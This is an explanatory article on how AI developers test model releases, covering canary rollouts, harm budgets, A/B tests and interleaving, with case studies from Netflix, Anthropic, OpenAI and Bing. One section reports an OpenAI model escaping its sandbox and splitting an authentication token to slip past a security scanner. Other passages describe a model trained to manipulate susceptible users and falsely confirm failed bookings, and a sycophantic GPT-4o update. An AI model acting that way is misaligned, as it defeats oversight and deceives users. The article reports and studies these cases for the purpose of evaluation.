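They report two cases from Netflix. In one, a new version of the app slightly lengthened the delay before films started, raising the median by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. The test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test caught it in about 11 seconds. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. These speeds depend on a huge number of events that software records automatically. False claims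 of checking occur far less often, and a grader has to read a conversation before it can count one.

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the candidate is as good as the current model. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second rule for ending the test. The developer names the smallest difference that would matter, and the candidate passes only when the data show with high confidence that the real difference is smaller. With too little data, the test remains inconclusive instead of passing the candidate by default.

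### Choosing the size of each stage

A sequential test can show a developer when to stop, but not how many users to add if all goes well. Many companies follow a timetable. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers release an app update on a fixed seven-day schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that sets the size of each stage from the results so far.

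The developer first chooses a harm budget *B*, the most extra harm it will accept over the whole rollout, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Each user who receives the candidate adds *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) to the total, the difference between that user's potential outcomes with the candidate and with the current model. The algorithm estimates the unobserved *Y*(0) from the control group. (Li and colleagues score outcomes so that harm is negative. The signs here are reversed to make harm positive.)

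At each stage the algorithm picks the largest number of users *m* for which

(expected total harm) + *z* × (standard deviation of total harm) ≤ *B*

where *z* depends on how much of the risk δ the developer allots to that stage. The total includes harm from earlier stages. At the first stage, the standard deviation is √(*m*²*s*² + *mv*). Here *s* measures how unsure the developer is about the candidate's average effect, and *v* measures how much outcomes vary by chance from user to user. Chance variation partly averages out as the group grows, so it contributes only *mv*. Uncertainty about the model doesn't average out, because a model that is worse than expected is worse for everyone who gets it.

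Suppose the developer knows that 2% of users receive a false claim of checking in a given week with the current model. It expects the same rate from the candidate, with an uncertainty of half a percentage point (one standard deviation). It plans two one-week stages and will accept a 5% risk of more than 100 extra users receiving a false claim. Splitting that risk evenly gives about 2.5% per stage and *z* ≈ 1.95. With *s* = 0.005 and *v* ≈ 0.039, the first group can have at most about 9,500 people, just under 1% of the assistant's million users.

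The size of the second week's group depends on what happens in the first.

| Candidate users who receive a false claim in week 1 | Estimated extra users affected | Most users who may have the candidate in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | −28 | 500,000 |
| 2.0% | 0 | 26,900 |
| 2.3% | 28 | 7,900 |
| 3.0% | 95 | 0 |

The group nearly triples if the candidate does as well as the current model and shrinks if it does a little worse. At 3.0%, the estimate is just within the budget, but the release stops because the true number could easily be over 100 already. At 1.7%, the algorithm immediately expands the group to its maximum of half the users, which is the best split for comparing two models.

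Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. They allowed a 5% risk of exceeding the budget, and the algorithm exceeded it in about 1.2% of runs, including runs with yes-or-no outcomes like the ones above. They also recreated a six-stage release at LinkedIn from summary statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a formal budget, but it roughly matched the one the algorithm would have produced when reserving part of its budget for later stages. Reserving part of the budget also helped in simulations where an update did harm at first and later improved, as it might if engineers repaired it during the rollout.

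The algorithm failed when the candidate's effect got worse at every stage, because it uses earlier results to set the size of each new group. An AI model's effect could easily worsen in this way. The first users may be employees who know its weaknesses, and people who try to misuse a model may take weeks to discover how. The algorithm also assumes that the model one user gets doesn't affect another user's outcome.

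A developer concerned with safety might object that the budget lets harm avoided earlier offset harm caused later. In the first row of the table, 28 users were spared a false claim, so the algorithm allows 28 more to receive one later. This is reasonable for lost revenue but harder to defend for injuries. The budget also covers only the harm that the developer measures. If the grader misses half of the false claims, a rollout that stays within a budget of 100 may affect 200 people.

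Caution also has a drawback, because a slow release keeps a better model from most users. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a two-stage canary on 13 streams of data, where models had to be retrained as conditions changed. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. But the study penalised every wrong prediction equally, so it didn't account for mistakes that are much worse than average, which are the main reason to use a canary release.

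### How OpenAI paused its long-running model

Some failures are alarming enough to stop a release without statistical evidence. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after several incidents. In one, the model broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub, where others adopted its method before OpenAI closed the submission.

In another case OpenAI describes, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved. It found that their solutions were private and tried to get them from the system that scored the answers. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never saw the whole string. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round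 the scanner.

OpenAI's existing controls checked actions one at a time, and each step of a plan like this can look harmless. OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session if the whole sequence of actions suggests that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor then alerts the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs.

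Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so its low severity was partly luck. The replay was also an imperfect test because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions.

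Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no further serious evasion of its safeguards. This is weak evidence that the repaired model was safe, since OpenAI didn't publish how many sessions those weeks covered.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that a company which keeps patching one failure after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The danger is that each patch removes the visible symptom and leaves its cause in place. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions does address a more general cause than any single incident. But new evaluations built from known failures can't show whether the unknown ones have gone too.

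### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

When a fault makes answers only somewhat worse, a developer may take weeks to be sure that it exists. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse. None came from a new model, but a change to these systems can alter what users receive too.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that from 5 August a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle longer texts. This was in effect an accidental canary release, but nobody knew about it, so nobody compared those requests with the rest. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

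Even a serious fault barely shows in the overall figures when it affects only 0.8% of traffic. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of answers, but complain about 10% of answers from the wrong servers. The overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Comparing complaint rates between servers would show a tenfold difference.

The error also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had consistently poor responses while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

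Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was a compiler bug that sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. The three faults overlapped, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that "each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Users' reports would therefore have conflicted even if they were all accurate.

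In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which also happened to hide the compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. For one model, Anthropic reversed the change as a precaution without reproducing the bug.

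Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A test that scores only the final answer won't detect a mistake that the model corrects along the way. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change.

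Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. It has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time. Such a test might have caught the compiler bug before it affected users, and more evaluations of finished answers cannot fully replace unit tests.

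### How overlapping changes hid the Claude Code faults

Something similar happened to Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Dates in effect | Sessions affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Those on the default setting | Less capable answers, but faster |
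| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those resumed after more than an hour idle | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Those on the newest version | Worse code |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Because each change affected different sessions at different times, together they looked like a general decline.

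Overlapping changes also make it hard to learn from a reversal. Anthropic restored the longer reasoning on 7 April, but the deletion bug stayed active for three more days, so users with resumed sessions still had reason to complain. An engineer who looked only at the total number of complaints could have concluded that the reasoning setting had been harmless. The bug also had a second, seemingly unrelated symptom. Anthropic believes it made people reach their usage limits faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would normally have kept in temporary storage.

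Two unrelated experiments then made the deletion bug harder to find. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. When engineers tried to reproduce the complaints, the product often worked correctly, even in the version customers used. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

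A developer can separate the effects of such changes by assigning each one to users at random and independently of the others. Three changes would give eight combinations. About half of the users with the deletion bug would also have the lower reasoning setting, as would about half of those without the bug, so comparing the two groups would isolate the bug's average effect. One change could still suppress another, but some users would have the bug without the change that hides it, and the fault would appear in their sessions.

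Anthropic had tested the instruction to write shorter messages for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran. The instruction later lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. The company has promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which a change waits at one stage before expanding. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have, which they must do to serve as the first canary group.

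### Which failures a canary release catches

A canary release is best at catching failures that are frequent, fast and visible. A film that won't play meets all three conditions, and Netflix detected that failure in 11 seconds. Stray Thai characters in an English answer are less frequent, but a simple program can search every answer for them.

False claims of checking are much harder to detect. Maria can't tell that the assistant never looked up her medicines, so she won't complain, and she may even give the answer a thumbs-up for sounding thorough. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. This can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but only if users react to them. To find failures that users don't notice, the developer has to grade a random sample of all conversations,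 including those that seemed to go well.

A rollout can finish before slow harm appears. If each stage takes a week and the harm takes two months to appear, everyone may have the candidate before it affects the first canary user. Longer stages help, but they leave users with the old model's faults for longer, and few companies would wait two months between stages.

Rare failures may not occur in a small canary release. If the candidate does something dangerous once in 200,000 conversations, a release covering 50,000 has a 78% chance of containing no case. A single case can justify stopping the release if it is dangerous enough, but a person or an automated monitor has to detect it. A developer that relies on complaints could have the conversation in its logs and never read it.

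## A/B tests that randomise users between two models

An A/B test assigns users at random to one of two models, which avoids the problem of a canary release that starts in a single country. Each user keeps the same model on every visit, and the developer compares the average outcomes of the two groups.

### What the difference in means estimates

Suppose *N* users take part. The developer draws *n* of them at random to receive the candidate, and the rest keep the current model. The estimate of the candidate's effect is the difference in means:

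*D* = (average outcome of candidate users) − (average outcome of current-model users)

Every user has the same probability, *n*/*N*, of entering the candidate group. A user who enters it adds *Y*(1)/*n* to that group's average, where *Y*(1) is the user's potential outcome with the candidate. Across all possible draws, each user's average contribution is therefore (*n*/*N*) × *Y*(1)/*n* = *Y*(1)/*N*. These contributions add up to the average of *Y*(1) over all *N* users, including those who never used the candidate. The same holds for the other group and *Y*(0), so the average of *D* across draws equals the candidate's average effect.

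If the developer picks the candidate group in some other way, *D* has two components:

*D* = (effect on the people who got the candidate) + (gap between the groups if both had kept the current model)

Suppose a canary release goes only to programmers. With the current model, 1% of programmers would receive a false claim of checking in a given week, compared with 2% of other users. The candidate raises the programmers' rate to 1.5%. The developer sees 1.5% in the canary group and 2% elsewhere, and wrongly concludes that the candidate is more honest. Random assignment would make the difference that the two groups would have shown with the current model zero on average, because it balances every trait between them, including traits that nobody recorded.

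Chance differences remain, but the developer can estimate their size. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the rates in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₀ users, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀]

If 230 of 10,000 users receive false claims from the candidate model and 200 of 10,000 receive them from the other model, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.7. The candidate could be worse or slightly better. With the same rates in groups of 100,000, the interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.43, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

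*False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) gives two conditions for this estimate to be unbiased: the no-interference assumption holds, and there is only one version of each model. Engineers break the second condition if they rewrite the candidate's system prompt halfway through the test, because *D* then describes a mixture of two products.

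Developers can also check the randomisation. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, recommend continuously running "A/A tests", which split users into two groups but give both the same product. If these tests find differences more often than expected by chance, something is wrong with the testing system. Another warning sign is a group much larger or smaller than the design specified.

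A sound test supports conclusions only about the users who took part, the weeks in which it ran and the outcome the developer measured. Random assignment doesn't correct errors in how that outcome is measured. Suppose 2% of the current model's answers flatter the user improperly, compared with 3% of the candidate's. If the grader catches 80% of the current model's cases but only half of the candidate's, which are subtler, it will report rates of 1.6% and 1.5%. The candidate will look slightly better even though it is worse, and adding users would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

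### How a popular update to GPT-4o failed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more flattering towards users. OpenAI released it partly because users in an A/B test had liked it, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to raise. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy.

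For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

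The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

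OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure. People immediately complained of absurd flattery. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

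The A/B test was probably right that users preferred HH, and neither account reports a fault in the test. OpenAI's teams later concluded that HH flattered users because training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. HH therefore probably won the test because of the same flattery that people complained about a few days later. OpenAI needed to know whether HH flattered people more than the version it would replace. A grader could have checked this using the same users' conversations.

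Other factors could explain the gap between the test and the public reaction. The test group was small, OpenAI published no figures from it, and the people who complained may have been a vocal minority. OpenAI also said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, so people might have tired of HH in a longer test. But a bigger or longer test would still have measured only whether people liked the model and kept using it.

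Using an A/B test to choose among several versions makes the problem worse. If five versions are equally useful but differ in how much they flatter people, and flattery raises approval, a developer that picks the most popular version will pick the most flattering one.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and went no further back because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. A test that compared HH's sycophancy only with GG's would therefore have set a low standard.

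Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine were admitted to hospital. These cases show how serious the stakes are, but not how many crises any particular update caused, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same people with another model. HH was the default for only a few days.

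### Why approval and return visits can rise with harm

Search engines had a similar problem long before chatbots. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives used both measures to judge long-term progress. Searches rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue rose because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the bad results.

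Bing's remedy was to count how often people came back. Searches per user equal sessions per user multiplied by searches per session. A better search engine should raise sessions per user, because satisfied people return, and may lower searches per session, because they find answers sooner. A later paper, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), still called more frequent visits "usually a strong sign that the treatment is useful".

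HH passed that test too. Return visits are a workable measure of search quality because people can usually tell whether they found the page they wanted. Someone who asks an assistant whether they were right to shout at their sister has no similar way to check the answer, so they may return because the advice was good or because the assistant took their side.

Experiments confirm that taking the user's side can both raise approval and do damage. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A product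 team would have seen different figures, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The same participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

This was in effect an A/B test with better outcome measures, and random assignment allows a causal conclusion. But the comparison was extreme, because the researchers told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences therefore partly reflect how people react to criticism, and two ordinary chatbots would probably differ less. The study also relied on intentions that participants stated immediately after the chat, and didn't check whether anyone apologised.

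Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to look for what they call disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, meaning conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt the assistant's moral judgements as their own, or hand over personal decisions. In 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred less than once in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average interaction.

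The pattern changed when the transcript showed signs of actual harm. Where users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs, often with signs of regret, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then told it "it wasn't me". Where users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, presumably because these users didn't know it was false. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal a harm that the user notices before the conversation ends, but a user who never notices the harm may give a thumbs-up.

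These ratings can't show that the disempowering behaviour caused the approval. People chose whether to rate, the rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who come looking for reassurance may tend to give higher ratings anyway. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide causal evidence, but only for sycophancy.

Training on people's preferences doesn't always make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model's scores also reward honesty and harmlessness, so they should be safer to train on than raw thumbs-up ratings, but choosing answers by them didn't eliminate disempowering replies.

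### When the average improves and some users suffer

As in a canary release, an average can hide serious harm to a few people, even when the developer measures the right outcome. Suppose a developer gives each model to 100,000 users and a month later asks them to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 100. The candidate raises the score by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2%, who are unusually susceptible to flattery. The average effect is

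0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58

If scores have a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error is about 0.2, so the test shows a clear improvement. The improvement in the average is real, but 2,000 people in the candidate group are much worse off. If the developer launches the model to a million users, it will harm about 20,000 of them.

The developer could easily detect a loss of 20 points if it knew who the 2,000 susceptible users were. It doesn't, but it may have information that correlates with susceptibility. Suppose one user in ten had shown signs of distress in conversations before the test, and this tenth contains half of the susceptible users.

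| Group | Share of all users | Susceptible users in the group | Average change in score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier signs of distress | 10% | 10% | −1.1 | ±0.7 |
| Everyone else | 90% | 1.1% | +0.8 | ±0.2 |
| All users | 100% | 2% | +0.6 | ±0.2 |

The harm is now visible, although nine out of ten people in the first group benefited. Splitting users by country would not have revealed the harm if susceptible people were equally common everywhere, because every country would have shown an improvement of about 0.6.

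A model can learn to treat a minority of users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from details in their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

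The researchers also tried using another model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a different setting, where a booking tool kept failing, the chatbot had learned to falsely tell users that their booking had succeeded. When it was trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking at all. A grader can therefore catch more of an old model's misbehaviour than of a new one's.

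That experiment is now two years old, and its users were language models. Part of its warning came true within six months, when OpenAI added real users' ratings to GPT-4o's training and the model became sycophantic. But OpenAI says the flattery appeared across ordinary use, which is why so many people noticed it in a weekend. A model that flattered only 2% of users would have drawn far fewer complaints, and the people affected would have been the least likely to complain. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that some real users reward harmful answers, but they don't show that any released model has learned to target those users.

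### Why the share of harmed users remains unknown

In the table of six users near the start, the candidate adds only one false claim overall, but two people, Maria and Ewa, are worse off. An A/B test can estimate the average effect, but *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that such a test generally can't determine the share of people made worse off, even with unlimited data.

Suppose 5% of users come to some harm with the current model and 4% with the candidate. The candidate may protect one user in a hundred and hurt nobody new. Or it may protect all of the original 5% and hurt a different 4%. The two cases produce identical data, because nobody sees the same person's outcome under both models. If the harm rates are *h*₀ with the current model and *h*₁ with the candidate, the share of people newly harmed lies between

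max(0, *h*₁ − *h*₀) and min(*h*₁, 1 − *h*₀)

which here means anywhere from 0% to 4%. Kallus therefore argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called" harmless.

Comparing subgroups can narrow the range for how many users the candidate newly harms. Suppose the harm rate rises from 10% to 22% among the tenth of users with earlier signs of distress, and falls from 4.4% to 2% among everyone else. The overall rates are still 5% and 4%. But at least 12% of the distressed group, or 1.2% of all users, must be people the candidate harms who would otherwise have been fine. The developer can weigh that harm against the larger number of users the candidate protects.

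### Choosing subgroups before the test

The developer should define these groups from information recorded before the test. If it instead compares people who used each model for more than three hours a day *during* the test, and the candidate encourages heavy use, the candidate's group will include some people who would have used the current model lightly. The two groups will then contain different kinds of people, and the comparison will lose the benefit of random assignment.

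Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness, and that it generally became more common as users showed more vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. A developer could use these findings to decide where to look, grouping users by the topics of their conversations in the month before the test, which the candidate model can't have affected. However, this would mean sorting users by emotional state, which many people would object to. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person from one to the next.

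The developer should also write down which groups of users it will compare before seeing the results. If the two models are identical and it tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without that list, a team that wants to stop a launch could search for a group that seems worse off, and a team that wants to proceed could dismiss a real harm as chance.

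A wider search is still useful for finding harms that nobody predicted. The developer can limit the search's false discovery rate, which is the expected share of its findings that are false. At a rate of 10%, a search that flags ten subgroups should include about one false alarm on average. The developer can then test those ten subgroups on new users. Kohavi and colleagues (2020) recommend similar caution with surprising results in general, and describe companies repeating such experiments with tens of millions of users.

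### Safety measures that can block a launch

Companies often compute more than a thousand measures for each A/B test, according to the same paper. If none of a thousand measures has really changed, about 50 will appear to change at the 5% level. Companies therefore base the decision on one or a few measures agreed in advance. They use the rest to understand what happened, and typically consider only results that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand.

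Combining all of a test's results into one score would be dangerous, because enough extra helpfulness could offset any amount of harm. The alternative is a "guardrail", a separate measure that can block a launch however good the other results are. Bing judged one advertising change by whether it raised revenue without worsening important measures of user engagement. The change raised revenue but made user measures worse. An AI developer could set guardrails on how often a model falsely claims to have checked something, or gives sycophantic answers to people in distress.

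With several guardrails, the result depends on whether harm must be shown to block the launch or safety must be shown to allow it. Suppose there are 20 independent safety measures, and the developer blocks the launch if the candidate is significantly worse on any of them at the 5% level. A candidate that is exactly as safe as the current model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which reduces that chance to about 5%. But it also makes the test more likely to miss real harm to users. A test that had an 80% chance of detecting a certain harm now has only a 37% chance.

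A developer can instead require the candidate to show on every measure that it is not worse by more than a stated margin. A candidate that exceeds the margin on even one measure then has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many measures there are, so no correction for multiple measures is needed. But each added measure makes a good model more likely to fail. If an equally safe candidate has an 80% chance of passing each measure, its chance of passing all 20 is about 1%. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, it needs about a 99.5% chance on each, which takes many more users. A short list of important guardrails is therefore better than a long list of everything the developer can measure.

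A developer can use both kinds of test on the same guardrail, but their results can appear to conflict. If the candidate's misbehaviour rate is between 0.05 and 0.15 percentage points higher and the margin is 0.2, the candidate is worse but still within the margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) simulated a rule that rejects such cases. When the two versions were equal, a well-powered guardrail test passed 95.0% of the time, and adding the check for deterioration lowered this to 93.0%. For a serious harm, that small reduction is worth accepting to avoid approving a decline just because it falls within the margin.

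### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even if they were known only from indirect measurements or testers' judgement, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to improve its A/B tests. The first promise matters most because it lets a vague but well-founded doubt outweigh a precise measurement of something else.

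OpenAI changed what it measured in later releases. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5 that August, says the company used a sycophancy score in training, then measured sycophancy in early A/B tests by grading a random sample of answers. The rate was 69% lower than the latest GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI had lacked this measurement in April, and it didn't depend on whether users liked the answers. However, OpenAI gave only the relative reduction. If 10% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, about 3% of GPT-5's still were. Whether an account is free or paid is also a poor guide to whether its user is vulnerable.

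The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, OpenAI published new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health.

By November, OpenAI was also measuring these problems in A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports wide error bars, because bad answers in sensitive situations are rare and the tests are small. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons longer, did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do worse than the October model in both the A/B test and offline evaluations, though the A/B result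 had low confidence. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would investigate further. Two weak signals in the same direction deserve more weight than either alone, and if release had required evidence that the new model was no worse, OpenAI would probably have needed more data before releasing GPT-5.1 Instant.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on offline evaluations about self-harm, but that OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during live experiments. OpenAI launched the model in March 2026 and promised to investigate the disparity. The live result may be more relevant, since OpenAI deliberately fills its offline evaluations with difficult conversations that are unlike average use. But the live experiments could also have included too few conversations about self-harm to reveal an increase, and the system card doesn't give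 the number.

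## Interleaved comparisons within one person's use

Interleaved comparisons show each person output from both models. The method comes from web search, where an A/B test of a small change to the ranking of results often takes weeks.

### How team-draft interleaving works

*How does clickthrough data reflect retrieval quality?* (Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims, 2008) introduced team-draft interleaving, which merges two rankings of web pages into one list. The name comes from the way two captains take turns picking players in friendly games.

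Suppose Maria types the names of her two medicines into a search engine that is testing a new ranking. Under the rules that Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, give for the method, the engine builds her results like this:

1. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first. It comes up for the candidate, so the candidate's top result, a pharmacy's page, goes at the top of the list.
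2. The current ranking adds its highest result that isn't already on the list, a hospital leaflet.
3. Each ranking has now added one page, so the engine tosses the coin again. This time the current ranking goes first. Its top two results are already on the list, so it adds its third, a news story.
4. The candidate adds its second result, a drug database.

| Position | Current ranking | Candidate ranking | What Maria sees | Added by |
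|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital leaflet | Pharmacy page | Pharmacy page | candidate |
| 2 | Pharmacy page | Drug database | Hospital leaflet | current |
| 3 | News story | Hospital leaflet | News story | current |
| 4 | Forum thread | Charity page | Drug database | candidate |

Maria clicks the drug database, which the candidate added, so this search counts as a win for the candidate. If she had also clicked the hospital leaflet, each ranking would have had one clicked page, and the engine would have ignored the search as a tie. Over thousands of searches, the ranking with more wins is the one people prefer. People tend to click whatever is near the top, but the coin gives both rankings the same chance of going first.

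The rules for crediting clicks can bias the comparison. An older method, balanced interleaving, tosses the coin only once, and in one version it credits each click to the ranking that placed the page higher. Suppose the candidate copies the current ranking but inserts one new page in second place, pushing three pages down. A click on any of those three counts for the current ranking, and only a click on the new page counts for the candidate. Random clicks will therefore favour the current ranking by three to one. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reports that balanced interleaving picked the wrong winner in 3 of 10 experiments at Amazon, and presents a correction.

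Team-draft interleaving avoids that bias, but *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that its average score can differ from the true difference in click rates. If the candidate wins 55% of the searches that aren't ties, people seem to prefer it, but the engineers don't know how many more clicks it would get on its own.

### How much traffic it saves

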